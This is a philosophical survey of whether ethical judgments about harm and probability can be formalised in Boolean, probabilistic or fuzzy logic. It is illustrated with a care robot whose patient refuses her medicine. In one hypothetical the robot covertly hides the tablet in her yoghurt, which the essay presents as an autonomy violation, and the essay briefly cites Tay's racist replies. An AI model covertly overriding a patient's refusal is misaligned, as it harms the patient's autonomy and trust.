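# Can ethical judgments about harm and probability be formalised in a fixed logic?

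## What is to be formalised, and the three logics proposed

When a parent decides whether a fever needs a doctor, or a town decides whether to allow houses on a flood plain, they weigh how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, and reach a verdict on whether the risk is acceptable. To formalise such a judgment is to write down values and rules that lead from a description of the case to the verdict, so that anyone who applies the rules to the same description reaches the same result. A fixed logic is a set of values and combination rules chosen before seeing the cases and applied unchanged to all of them. The three main candidates are Boolean logic, where a statement is either true or false; standard probability, where a number expresses how likely a statement is to be true; and fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree. The choice has also mattered in practice since the early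 2000s, because researchers have tried to build ethical decision making into software and need a notation for it.

### A patient who refuses her medicine

In a case that recurs in that research, a care robot brings a competent adult patient (one able to make her own medical decisions) her medicine when it is due, and she refuses to take it. Should the robot try again to change her mind, or treat her answer as final? Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, call this the Patient Dilemma. They adapted it from earlier work by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen, and their robot can accept the refusal, try again now, or try again later. The simulated robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) reminds residents to take their medicine and detects with good accuracy whether they have. It can also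 report a missed dose at once to a care worker off site instead of reminding the resident again.

Whichever action the robot takes, somebody first has to make several judgments, either on the spot or in advance when writing the software. These include how likely she is to fall ill if she skips this dose, and how much a second request would change that. In the version of the dilemma in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025), the medicine would "very likely" help with some health problems. That gives a rough likelihood of benefit but leaves open how soon, and how badly, she would suffer without it. Severity has to be judged separately from likelihood, because skipping a vitamin tablet might be as likely to do some harm as skipping a heart drug, but would leave her tired for a morning rather than in intensive care for a night.

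The harms also differ in kind, so somebody has to compare them. Dyoub and Lisi list three duties from biomedical ethics that the robot may satisfy or violate: respect for autonomy (her right to decide for herself), nonmaleficence (not harming her) and beneficence (doing her good). Trust is also at stake, though it is not on their list. If a machine pesters a patient every ten minutes, she may start to hide her pills or stop reporting how she feels. Knowing the probabilities and having a perfect scale of illness would not determine how much damage to her health outweighs a given amount of pressure on her will.

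The remaining judgment is about acceptability. Two nurses may agree that she has a 5 per cent chance of relapse, agree on how bad a relapse would be, and agree that it would be worse than nagging. One may still leave her alone while the other phones her, because they disagree about which risks a carer may let a patient choose to run.

### What "formalise" can mean

The claim that one of the three logics captures these judgments may be descriptive, meaning that the logic, given what a nurse knows about the patient, returns the judgment nurses actually make. Observing nurses would test this. The claim may instead be normative, about how nurses ought to judge, whatever they do now. Or it may be an engineering claim that a robot running on the logic behaves acceptably where people use it.

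Engineers have their own standard of success, which is how well a model works. In the editorial *Fuzzy Models*, Bezdek (1993) wrote that fuzzy models sometimes work better than familiar ones and sometimes do not, and he called this "really the only criterion that should be used to judge any model". Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, had a similarly practical first reason for trying to make ethics computable, which was to avert harmful behaviour by increasingly autonomous machines. They also expected benefits for ethics itself, which goes beyond the engineers' standard. A robot that passes every refusal straight to a human nurse might do very well on a ward by that standard, even if its rule neither describes anybody's reasoning nor states an ideal.

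The fact that people do not judge in a certain way does not show that they ought not to, because a norm can be correct even when people fail to follow it. If people give a different answer from the one a descriptive theory predicts, the theory is to that extent false. Under a standard of correct judgment, the same answer counts as an error and leaves the standard unchanged, just as a mistake in adding up a bill leaves arithmetic unchanged.

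In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and she will pay 10 cents for any swap to a stamp she likes better. A dealer can lead her round this circle for as long as he pleases. After six swaps she holds the stamp she came in with and is 60 cents poorer. Real people may well have circular preferences, and if they do, the descriptive claim that preferences never run in a circle is false. The normative claim that they ought not to is untouched, and the collector's losses are in fact the most famous argument for it. (That argument has assumptions of its own, chiefly that she will always pay something for the next swap, whatever she has paid already.)

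The two claims are still connected, though. If people keep breaking a rule after someone has explained it, corrected their facts and given them time to think, a defender of the rule has to say what mistake they are making, and they may not be making one.

### "And", "or" and "not"

The three logics differ most clearly in how they treat compound statements. Boolean logic gives every statement the value 1 (true) or 0 (false). "A and B" has the value 1 if both parts do, "A or B" has the value 1 if at least one part does, and "not A" has the opposite value to A. The value of a compound statement therefore depends only on the values of its parts, a property logicians call truth-functionality.

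Probability replaces the two values with a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a statement is to be true. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published its standard axioms in 1933, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists them. No probability is below 0. The statement that covers every possibility has probability 1. And if A and B cannot both be true, then

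P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

This last axiom is additivity. Psillos and Stergiou (2024) illustrate it with a die in *Probability and Induction*. The chance of rolling 1, 2, 3 or 4 is the chance of rolling 1 or 2 plus the chance of rolling 3 or 4. On a fair die, this is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Suppose the patient has a 0.2 chance of a mild relapse treated at home and a 0.05 chance of a hospital admission. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the chance of one or the other is 0.25.

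The rule for "not" follows from the axioms. A and not-A exclude each other and together cover every possibility, so P(not A) = 1 − P(A). Where A and B can both be true, adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). But probability is not truth-functional, because no formula gives P(A and B) from P(A) and P(B) alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* gives the example that the chance of sun at noon tomorrow and the chance of rain at midnight do not fix the chance of both, since the two events are not in general independent.

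Fuzzy logic keeps truth-functionality and drops the restriction to two values. If A is true to degree x and B to degree y, then in the best-known version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* traces to the computer scientist Joseph Goguen,

- "A and B" is true to degree min(x, y), the smaller of the two;
- "A or B" is true to degree max(x, y), the larger of the two;
- "not A" is true to degree 1 − x.

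When every input is 0 or 1, these rules give the same answers as Boolean logic. In the table, A is 0.7 and B is 0.4, except in the Boolean column, where A is true and B is false.

| Statement | Boolean (A = 1, B = 0) | Probability (0.7 and 0.4) | Fuzzy (0.7 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | between 0.1 and 0.4 (0.28 if independent) | 0.4 |
| A or B | 1 | between 0.7 and 1 (0.82 if independent) | 0.7 |
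| not A | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and not A | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A or not A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

If "she is severely ill" is true to degree 0.7, then "she is severely ill and she is not" is true to degree 0.3, but the probability of that contradiction is always 0.

Fuzzy logic is a family of logics, and min is only one of its rules for "and". Another rule multiplies the two degrees. A third, named after the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds them, subtracts 1, and returns 0 if the result is negative. With min, "A and A" is exactly as true as A, but multiplication lowers a degree of 0.7 to 0.49. For the values in the table, min gives 0.4, the top of the range in the probability column; multiplication gives 0.28, the value for independent events; and Łukasiewicz's rule gives 0.1, the bottom of the range. The probability of "A and B" depends on how A and B are related, whereas each fuzzy rule calculates its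 result from the two degrees alone. A fixed fuzzy logic therefore requires choosing one rule before seeing the cases.

The degrees come from a membership function, a rule that assigns each measured value the degree to which it falls under a word. Suppose a designer decides that 37.5 °C counts as a "high fever" to degree 0 and 39.5 °C to degree 1, with a straight line in between. A patient at 38.5 °C then has a high fever to degree 0.5. Dyoub and Lisi use functions of this general kind to turn scores for the patient's illness and state of mind into words such as "high" and "bad". The mathematics doesn't determine where the line starts or what shape it has. In Bezdek's example, the set of numbers from 6 to 8 has exactly one membership function, since every number is either in it or out, but the set of numbers "close to 7" has infinitely many, including a staircase and a triangle. The modeller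 chooses one to suit the task.

### The two bottles

A number such as 0.7, attached to a statement, can express either uncertainty or vagueness. Uncertainty means not knowing which facts hold, and more information could remove it. Vagueness remains even when all the facts are known, because the word has no sharp boundary between what it applies to and what it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. No measurement of him or analysis of the word "tall" will settle whether he is tall.

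The usual illustration of the difference comes from Bezdek's editorial. A traveller who has spent a week in the desert without a drink finds two bottles and must drink from one. The label on bottle A gives its contents a membership of 0.91 in the set of drinkable liquids, while the label on bottle B gives a probability of 0.91 that its contents are drinkable. Bezdek expects most people to choose A. A membership of 0.91 means that the liquid is fairly similar to perfectly drinkable ones, so A might hold swamp water but not hydrochloric acid. B has about a one in ten chance of holding something unsavoury, possibly deadly.

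Then the traveller inspects both bottles. A holds beer and B holds hydrochloric acid. The membership of A is still 0.91, because inspecting the beer doesn't change how drinkable it is. The probability for B drops from 0.91 to 0. The choice between the bottles also depends on the size of the numbers. Bezdek thinks many people would switch to B if both labels read 0.5, because they would prefer an even chance of a proper drink to a liquid that is only half drinkable. He treats probability as a frequency over many trials, but the contrast also holds for someone who treats it as a degree of belief, because that belief also falls to 0 when the traveller finds the acid.

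The bottles show that "how drinkable is it?" and "how likely is it to be drinkable?" are separate questions. Researchers disagree about whether each needs its own mathematics. Woodall and Davis (1994) replied that one can use probability in a way much closer to Bezdek's use of membership. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, the mathematician Émile Borel had already proposed in 1907 to represent vague words with probabilities, because speakers vary in how they apply such words.

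The patient's case involves both uncertainty and vagueness, often in the same sentence. It is uncertain whether she will relapse by Friday, but everyone will know on Friday. Doctors could have every test result and it may still be unclear whether her condition counts as "severe". The sentence "She will probably suffer serious harm" is uncertain because it is about the future and vague because of the word "serious".

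### Ranking the options

The robot's designers need a preference ordering, a ranking of options from better to worse, because neither a probability nor a degree of truth determines whether pressing her is worse than letting her go without the medicine. Its basic relation is "at least as good as". One option is strictly better than another if it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold, and two options are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

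An ordering is complete if it ranks every two options, counting a tie as a ranking, and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked. Theorists usually require transitivity as well: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This requirement is controversial even apart from circular preferences like the stamp collector's. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first of 1,000 cups of coffee has no sugar, and each later cup has one grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems exactly as good as the next, yet the first is clearly better than the last. A delayed dose has the same structure, because one more minute never seems to matter but a day may matter a great deal.

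A partial ordering can be enough to act on. If a designer ranks "try again later" above both "try again now" and "accept the refusal", the robot can act even though nobody has ranked the other two against each other. The trouble starts when the top options are the ones left unranked. Some of these gaps can be filled in exactly one way once a person has learned more or thought longer. Others could be filled in several ways, with nothing yet to determine which. Some may never be filled, because the options differ in respects that people cannot compare on a common scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend. Moral philosophers discuss gaps of this kind as moral dilemmas. It is disputed whether health against autonomy is one of them or only a comparison that nobody has yet thought through.

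The patient, her doctor and the robot's manufacturer may also rank the three actions differently, and the rules for "and", "or" and "not" do not determine which ranking to use. Somebody has to supply an ordering from outside the logic. According to the relocation argument, this means that fuzzy methods only move ethical disagreement into the orderings and weights they take as input.

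## The case for yes-or-no rules and thresholds

Defenders of two-valued rules argue that a verdict should be either "permitted" or "forbidden", because anything finer has to be reduced to one of the two before anybody can act on it. When the patient refuses her medicine, for example, the care robot either asks her again or does not. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, remarks that "actions are simply performed or not performed", although most of the paper attacks absolute rules.

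This is a good argument, but only for using two values at the last step. A thermostat measures the temperature on a fine scale and then switches the boiler on or off, and a nurse could weigh harms by degrees and then decide. Defenders justify using two values in the rules that lead to the verdict by pointing to what people can do with such rules. The patient's family can read them before the robot arrives and predict how it will behave. If they think it behaved wrongly, they can appeal by naming the rule it broke, and an inspector can check whether they are right.

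### Principles in symbolic logic

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, develop yes-or-no rules for deontological ethics, which judges acts by duties and not only by results. They write each principle in symbolic logic and derive from it a "test proposition" for each act the machine proposes. The act is ethical only if that proposition is true. Machine learning and other kinds of observation help determine whether it is true, but never supply the principles, because a machine that learns principles from people also picks up their faults. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned conversation from Twitter users, soon began answering racist remarks with racist remarks of its own.

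Their first principle, generalization, applies to plans of the form "for reasons C, do A". A plan passes if the agent can rationally believe it possible that everyone with reasons C does A while C still holds for the agent, who also does A. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip because it gets her there sooner. If all ambulances did this, other motorists might stop making way, and the siren would no longer get her there sooner. Whether motorists would do so is a question of fact, on which anyone can collect evidence.

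A second principle protects autonomy. Nobody may adopt a plan that they are bound to think conflicts with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person gives informed consent. Two plans conflict if the reasons for both can hold together but the acts cannot both happen. Our patient plans to go without her tablet because she does not want it. If the robot hides the tablet in her yoghurt because the dose is due, its plan violates the principle, since she cannot both swallow the tablet and go without it. Asking her again satisfies the principle, because she can hear the question and still refuse.

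But the answer depends on how someone describes the patient's plan. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a pedestrian steps into the road to catch a bus, and a bystander drags her back from a car she has not noticed. The bystander does not violate her autonomy, because her plan was to cross if no car was coming. Suppose the patient refuses her tablet because she wrongly believes she has already had today's. Her plan is then to refuse a second tablet, so hiding the first one in her yoghurt passes the autonomy test. Many nurses would still object. The logic gives a definite answer for each description of what she is refusing, but a person has to choose the description.

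### Deciding where "severe" begins

A two-valued rule also needs every word in it either to apply or not to apply. Lawmakers often achieve this by setting a threshold. A speed limit replaces "dangerously fast" with a number, and a voting age does the same for "mature enough to vote". Driving at 31 miles an hour is barely more dangerous than driving at 30, but a fixed limit is useful because drivers know it in advance and a court can establish afterwards whether they exceeded it. A hospital could similarly define "severe harm", for the robot's purposes, as harm that keeps the patient in hospital for at least 72 hours.

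The ordinary word resists this treatment, as the sorites paradox shows (the name comes from the Greek for "heap"):

1. A relapse that keeps her in hospital for 30 days is a severe harm.
2. If a stay of some length is a severe harm, so is a stay one minute shorter.
3. Therefore a stay of one minute is a severe harm.

Thirty days are 43,200 minutes, so applying the second premise 43,199 times leads to the conclusion, and each step is valid in Boolean logic. The conclusion is absurd and the first premise is hard to deny, which leaves the second premise to reject. But in Boolean logic, rejecting it means accepting that some particular minute turns a stay that is not severe into one that is. Fuzzy logicians answer that the second premise is almost, but not completely, true. Two other replies keep classical logic, the standard logic in which every statement is either true or false.

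Epistemicists such as the philosopher Timothy Williamson accept that there is such a minute but hold that nobody can know which one it is. On this view, vagueness is a kind of uncertainty that no investigation can remove, so a nurse who has to decide whether a four-day stay would be severe has a right answer to look for but cannot find it. She can still act sensibly by setting the robot's limit well below where she guesses the boundary is, if missing a severe case would be much worse than a false alarm.

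Supervaluationists, following the philosopher Kit Fine, hold that there are many acceptable ways to make "severe" precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose the acceptable boundaries run from one day to seven. Then a ten-day stay is severe, a three-hour stay is not, and "a four-day stay is severe" is neither true nor false. But "a four-day stay is either severe or not severe" is true, because it holds on every acceptable boundary. The second premise of the paradox is false, because every acceptable boundary makes it fail at some minute, a different one for each boundary. Supervaluationists therefore keep the logical truths of Boolean logic but give up the claim that every sentence is either true or false.

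On this view, the nurse may choose where to draw the line within a range. She must count the ten-day stay as severe, but she can classify the four-day stay either way without misusing the word, so she needs some other reason to decide, such as the harm false alarms do. This fits speed limits well, since a legislator who picks 30 over 31 is making an acceptable choice rather than discovering the correct number. However, the ends of the range are also blurred, so the same problem arises when somebody has to say which boundaries are acceptable.

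Some defenders of two-valued logic object to degrees on moral grounds. In *Laws of Thought and Fuzzy Logic*, Ogbunkwu argues that graded truth invites relativism and makes wrongdoing seem trivial. His example is a scale on which not stealing scores 0, minor stealing between 0.1 and 0.4, and armed robbery above 0.8. He argues that such degrees can affect only the punishment, since a small theft is still a theft. That distinction is sound, and it also applies on the ward, where the robot either gave her the tablet against her will or did not, however much harm followed. But it does not count against fuzzy logic, because his numbers measure how serious a theft is. A fuzzy logician can agree that pocketing an apple is theft to degree 1 and serious to degree 0.1. Ogbunkwu also predicts that grading leads to social disorder, but he gives no observations to support this, and courts have long graded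 thefts by seriousness while still convicting the thieves.

### Rules with exceptions

A designer can handle exceptions to a rule such as "do not ask again after a refusal" without using degrees. Dennis and Perea del Olmo show how in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*. Their program uses three kinds of rule. A strict rule always holds, like "whales are mammals". A defeasible rule usually holds, like "mammals live on dry land", but further information can override it. A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. A priority relation determines which rule applies when two conflict.

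For the care robot, a designer might write:

- Strict rule: digoxin is a heart drug.
- Rule 1 (defeasible): if a dose is due, the robot ought to ask her to take it.
- Rule 2 (defeasible): if she has refused, the robot ought not to ask.
- Rule 3 (defeasible): if she has refused a heart drug, the robot ought to ask.
- Defeater: if she has left written instructions that nobody is to ask her twice, the robot has no duty to ask.

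The designer ranks rule 2 above rule 1, rule 3 above rule 2, and the defeater above rule 3. Except where strict rules settle the matter, an "ought" follows if some applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger rule supporting the "ought". If the patient refuses a vitamin tablet, rule 2 overrides rule 1 and the robot leaves her alone. If she refuses digoxin, rule 3 overrides rule 2 and the robot asks again. If she refuses digoxin and has left the instructions, the defeater blocks rule 3, so the robot has no duty to ask again. It has no duty not to ask either, because a defeater cannot establish a conclusion and rule 2 is still weaker than rule 3. The designer therefore has to add a default.

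Every "ought" here is either provable or not provable, with nothing in between. What differs from Boolean logic is that a new fact can remove a conclusion, as the written instructions do. A designer can also add an exception later without rewriting the general rule, which Dennis and Perea del Olmo think makes the rules easier for patients and staff to follow. (Whether anyone could ever list all the exceptions is a separate dispute.)

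They tried their program on Mrs A., an 88-year-old with severe anaemia and possibly a fatal stomach bleed. Given only the medical facts, the program recommended obtaining consent, examining her, treating her and consulting her next of kin. When they added that she refused, the recommendations stayed the same, because under one rule, anaemia was a reason to doubt her capacity to decide. When they added a living will containing the refusal, the program recommended nothing. They were not fully satisfied, partly because the program recommended both consent and an examination but could not express that the examination depends on getting consent first.

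Yet the logic cannot produce the priorities. If the robot's designer ranks rule 2 above rule 3, the robot stops asking about digoxin, and the new derivation is as valid as the old one. If she ranks neither above the other, neither conclusion follows. Dennis and Perea del Olmo acknowledge that the outcomes are ethical only if someone has specified the rules and priorities correctly. They suggest learning the priorities from a consensus of ethicists and letting users change them later. Two-valued rules are therefore in the same position as the fuzzy methods that the relocation argument criticises.

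### When the harm is only possible

So far the robot has known which rules apply, but often it knows only that an act might break one. Han, Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty*, combine yes-or-no constraints with probabilities. Their program first discards every option that breaks a constraint, such as one against intentional killing, and then ranks the rest by preferences that the programmer supplies. In one case a runaway trolley is heading for five people. Each has a 3/5 chance of getting help, and dies with probability 4/10 if helped and for certain if not. Each therefore dies with probability 0.64, and all five die with probability 0.64⁵, or about 0.11. The programmer can use such numbers in the ranking, but one who wants an absolute constraint must still decide how the program should treat an option that has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it.

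Huemer considers three answers. The first is that the constraint forbids any act that has any chance of breaking it. But if the robot must never do anything that could seriously harm the patient, it can't ask again, because she might get up in anger and fall, and it can't leave her alone, because she might relapse. Almost every act has some chance of causing harm, so such a rule forbids almost everything, including doing nothing. Similarly, a court that had to be certain of guilt could never convict anyone.

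If the constraint instead applied only when the violation is certain, it would hardly ever apply. The autonomy test of Kim and colleagues comes close to requiring certainty. In one of their examples, a driver can save a pedestrian by braking hard, but the car behind may run into her. Braking passes the test because she can rationally believe that the other driver might escape injury, even if that is improbable, so it would still pass if the chance of injuring him were 95 per cent.

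That leaves a threshold. Suppose the robot may accept a refusal if the resulting risk of a serious relapse is below 2 per cent, and each missed dose carries a 1 per cent risk, independently of the others. The patient refuses ten doses in a row, and the robot accepts each refusal because each passes. The chance of at least one relapse is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096,

or 9.6 per cent, almost five times the limit. If the robot had considered the ten missed doses on the first day as a single act, the same rule would have forbidden it.

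Huemer thinks this conflicts with a principle he calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if A and B are each permissible whether or not one does the other, then it is permissible to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases such as a bomb that cutting either of two wires will defuse but cutting both will set off. Missed doses, as described here, do not interact in that way, because each adds its own small risk regardless of the rest.

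The hospital could cap the total risk at 2 per cent a month. Two missed doses come to 1.99 per cent and a third brings the total to 2.97, so the robot would accept her refusal on Monday and Tuesday but not on Wednesday, although Wednesday's tablet matters no more than Monday's. This may be tolerable for one patient and one month, and safety rules for radiation workers similarly cap their yearly exposure. Huemer's objection is stronger where many people act. If a jury has to count the risks that all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises towards certainty with every trial. If it counts only its own, a jury that has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need 99 per cent certainty in a case where a new jury would need 95.

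Limiting the risk to each individual does not help either. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by destroying a city picked at random from ten, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A limit of 10 per cent per person forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city, because each inhabitant's risk is only 10 per cent. In the patient's case the limit changes nothing, because all ten risks fall on her.

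### The lottery paradox

The same difficulty arises with beliefs. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* (2007) restates the philosopher Henry Kyburg's 1961 paradox about a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Suppose it is rational to accept any statement with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so it is rational to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. If it is also rational to accept "A and B" whenever it is rational to accept A and rational to accept B, then it is rational to accept that no ticket will win. But one ticket is certain to win, so it is also rational to accept that one will, and therefore to accept a contradiction.

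*Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Igor Douven, names the three principles that conflict. The Lockean Thesis permits believing a statement if and only if its probability is above a threshold, the Conjunction Principle permits joining beliefs with "and", and the No Contradictions Principle rules out believing a contradiction. Kyburg gave up the Conjunction Principle. It is hard for a robot that runs on Boolean logic to do the same, because joining true statements with "and" is one of the logic's basic operations. A threshold rounds "this missed dose will do no harm" up from 0.99 to 1. Boolean logic then treats ten such statements as certain and gives their conjunction the value 1, although its probability is only about 0.90.

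### Ignoring small risks

A defender of absolute duties might reply that people are entitled to ignore very small risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this discounting and notes that it lets absolutist theories guide action under risk. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, builds it into a formal theory in which headaches matter only when nobody's life is at stake. Without discounting, such a theory forbids driving to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills, because the drive might kill somebody.

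Discounting has a fault of its own, because what the agent may ignore depends on how she counts outcomes. Smith illustrates this with a pile of 10 million pills, of which one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If the agent may ignore risks below one in 5 million, she may give her friend a pill. Suppose instead that ten pills are poisoned. If she counts "he gets a poisoned pill" as one outcome, its probability is one in a million, and she may not ignore it. If she counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million, and she may ignore them all. If she counts the harmless pills separately too, she ignores every possible outcome, and the calculation has no answer.

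Smith proposes ignoring a risk if its outcome would be abnormal enough, meaning that it would call for enough explanation, and using probability to weigh the rest. A fatal crash on a short, sober drive calls for an explanation, such as failed brakes. Picking a particular poisoned pill at random calls for none, so the rule does not allow ignoring that risk, however large the pile. The abnormality of "A or B" is the lower of the two abnormalities, so dividing an outcome that cannot be ignored into smaller ones cannot make them all ignorable. The same rule is awkward in the patient's case, because if a relapse after any one missed dose would be abnormal enough to ignore, then so would a relapse after at least one of ten, and the accumulated 9.6 per cent risk drops out of the calculation.

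Huemer prefers to give up absolute priority. On his view, if the reason against an act that is certain to break a duty has weight W, the reason against an act with probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. A 1 per cent risk counts a hundredth as much as a certainty, ten such risks count ten times as much as one, and no threshold is needed. Rights and justice can still weigh so heavily that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. But a large enough benefit can then outweigh any duty, including the duty not to punish the innocent, which absolutists deny.

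## The case for probability and expected harm

Huemer proposes weighing harms by their probability, which requires numbers for how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Defenders of standard probability argue that anyone whose degrees of belief break the axioms of probability is making a mistake, whatever the subject. They derive the sizes of harms from people's preferences between gambles.

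### Bets that lose whatever happens

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair according to a person's degrees of belief but together lose her money whatever happens. The philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the possibility in passing in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea in the 1930s.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a nurse believes to degree 0.2 that a patient will have a mild relapse and to degree 0.05 that the patient will be in hospital. Additivity then requires her to believe to degree 0.25 that one or the other will happen. But she believes it to degree 0.34, perhaps because "some kind of relapse" sounds more likely to her than the kinds do when she considers them separately.

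A bet with a stake of $100 pays $100 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the nurse believes the statement to degree q, her fair price for the bet is 100q dollars, whether she is buying or selling. So a bookmaker sells her a bet on "either relapse" for $34 and buys two bets from her, one on the mild relapse for $20 and one on the hospital admission for $5.

| What happens | Bet bought on either relapse | Bet sold on mild relapse | Bet sold on hospital | Her total |
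|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild relapse | +$66 | −$80 | +$5 | −$9 |
| Hospital | +$66 | +$20 | −$95 | −$9 |
| Neither | −$34 | +$20 | +$5 | −$9 |

If her degree for "either relapse" were below 0.25, the bookmaker would reverse each bet. Someone who set prices by fuzzy logic's max rule would price it at $20 and lose $5 for certain. (A fuzzy logician can reply that degrees of truth were never meant as prices for bets.)

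The general theorem is that if betting prices break one of the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that prices obeying the axioms never allow a guaranteed loss, given some limits on which bets count. Without the converse, the argument would be weak, because obeying the axioms might not protect a bettor either.

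An obvious objection is that the nurse can refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds another from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who points out that if the bookmaker took the other side of each bet, the same prices would guarantee her a gain. So the problem with her beliefs can't be that they will cost her money. Ramsey's remarks suggest a better reading, which is that she values the same thing in two different ways. The two small bets together pay exactly what the large one pays, yet she values them at $25 as separate bets and $34 as a single bet. That inconsistency is a fault even if she never bets.

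This reading still assumes that her degrees of belief fix the prices she considers fair, and that the value of several bets together is the sum of their separate values. The second assumption can fail when bets are valued in money. In the encyclopedia's example, a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. Measuring the bets by how much he values the results avoids that problem, but then the argument for probability depends partly on a theory of preference. That seems acceptable for a nurse whose beliefs about relapse exist to guide what she does.

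### Cox's theorem

The physicist Richard Cox reached the same axioms without mentioning bets in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961), which developed an article he had published in 1946. He assumed that how probable a statement is on some evidence determines how probable its negation is on that evidence, and that the probability of "A and B" depends only on how probable one of them is on the evidence and how probable the other is once we add the first to the evidence. He illustrated the second assumption with the medieval traveller Sir John Maundeville, who reported that people could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat. To believe him on his word, we must think it probable that he wrote from memory rather than imagination and that, if he did, his memory was sound.

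If Bel(A | X) is the degree of belief in A on evidence X, the two assumptions are that there are functions S and F such that

Bel(not A | X) = S(Bel(A | X)),

Bel(A and B | X) = F(Bel(A | B and X), Bel(B | X)).

In probability theory, S(x) is 1 − x and F(x, y) is x times y. Cox showed, without assuming these forms, that under some further conditions every measure of belief that fits the two equations is a probability on some scale. He compared the choice of scale to measuring a staircase either by its angle or by the ratio of rise to run. The main step uses the two ways to group "A and B and C". Both must give the same result, so F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z), and a sufficiently smooth F that satisfies this equation is multiplication on some scale.

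The further conditions are stronger than they look. Halpern points out in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* that representing beliefs by real numbers rules out beliefs that cannot be compared, since any two real numbers can be. He also recalls a counterexample by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which S(x) is 1 − x and F takes the smaller of its two inputs, as the best-known fuzzy "and" does. It satisfies both equations but cannot be rescaled into a probability. Requiring F to rise whenever either input rises, as long as both are above 0, excludes this counterexample, because the smaller of 0.3 and 0.7 stays at 0.3 when 0.7 becomes 0.9. But Halpern found another counterexample that meets this requirement. A standard repair is to assume that degrees of belief come as close as one likes to every value between 0 and 1, which takes infinitely many statements. Halpern does not find this assumption natural,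 and a robot with a few hundred statements about one patient would not satisfy it.

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, avoids both conditions. He assumes neither that degrees of belief are numbers nor that all of them are comparable. His four requirements are:

- logically equivalent descriptions receive the same plausibility;
- introducing a new name for something changes nothing;
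- adding irrelevant information changes nothing;
- if the premise guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, A is strictly less plausible than B.

From these he derives both the rules of probability and the numerical values. The plausibility of A on premise X is the number of ways of assigning true and false that make both A and X true, divided by the number that make X true. Suppose the premise says only that the patient will not relapse unless she misses a dose. Three combinations fit it: she misses a dose and relapses, misses one and does not relapse, or does neither. She relapses in one of the three, so the plausibility of relapse is 1/3. No doctor would treat her on the basis of that figure, and any evidence that relapses are rarer has to be added to the premise.

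Van Horn and Cox both assume Boolean logic, and that assumption matters most here. The philosopher Mark Colyvan objects to it in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, and concludes that the theorem does not show probability to be the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Boolean logic is well suited to the question of whether the patient will be in hospital on Friday, but it may not suit the question of whether her condition is "severe", if one doubts that it must be either severe or not severe. Cox's theorem does not give a reason to reject that doubt, because it assumes Boolean logic from the start.

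### Being closer to the truth

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce argued that Dutch books are too practical to show what is wrong with the beliefs themselves. He proposed judging beliefs by their accuracy, meaning how close they are to the truth. The ideal degree of belief is 1 in a true statement and 0 in a false one. A common measure, the Brier score, adds up the squared distances from these ideals across all the statements, so a lower score is better.

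The nurse's degrees of belief were 0.2 for a mild relapse, 0.05 for hospital and 0.34 for either. These violate additivity, because the first two sum to 0.25, whereas 0.23, 0.08 and 0.31 obey it.

| What happens | Penalty for 0.2, 0.05, 0.34 | Penalty for 0.23, 0.08, 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild relapse | 1.0781 | 1.0754 |
| Hospital | 1.3781 | 1.3754 |
| Neither | 0.1581 | 0.1554 |

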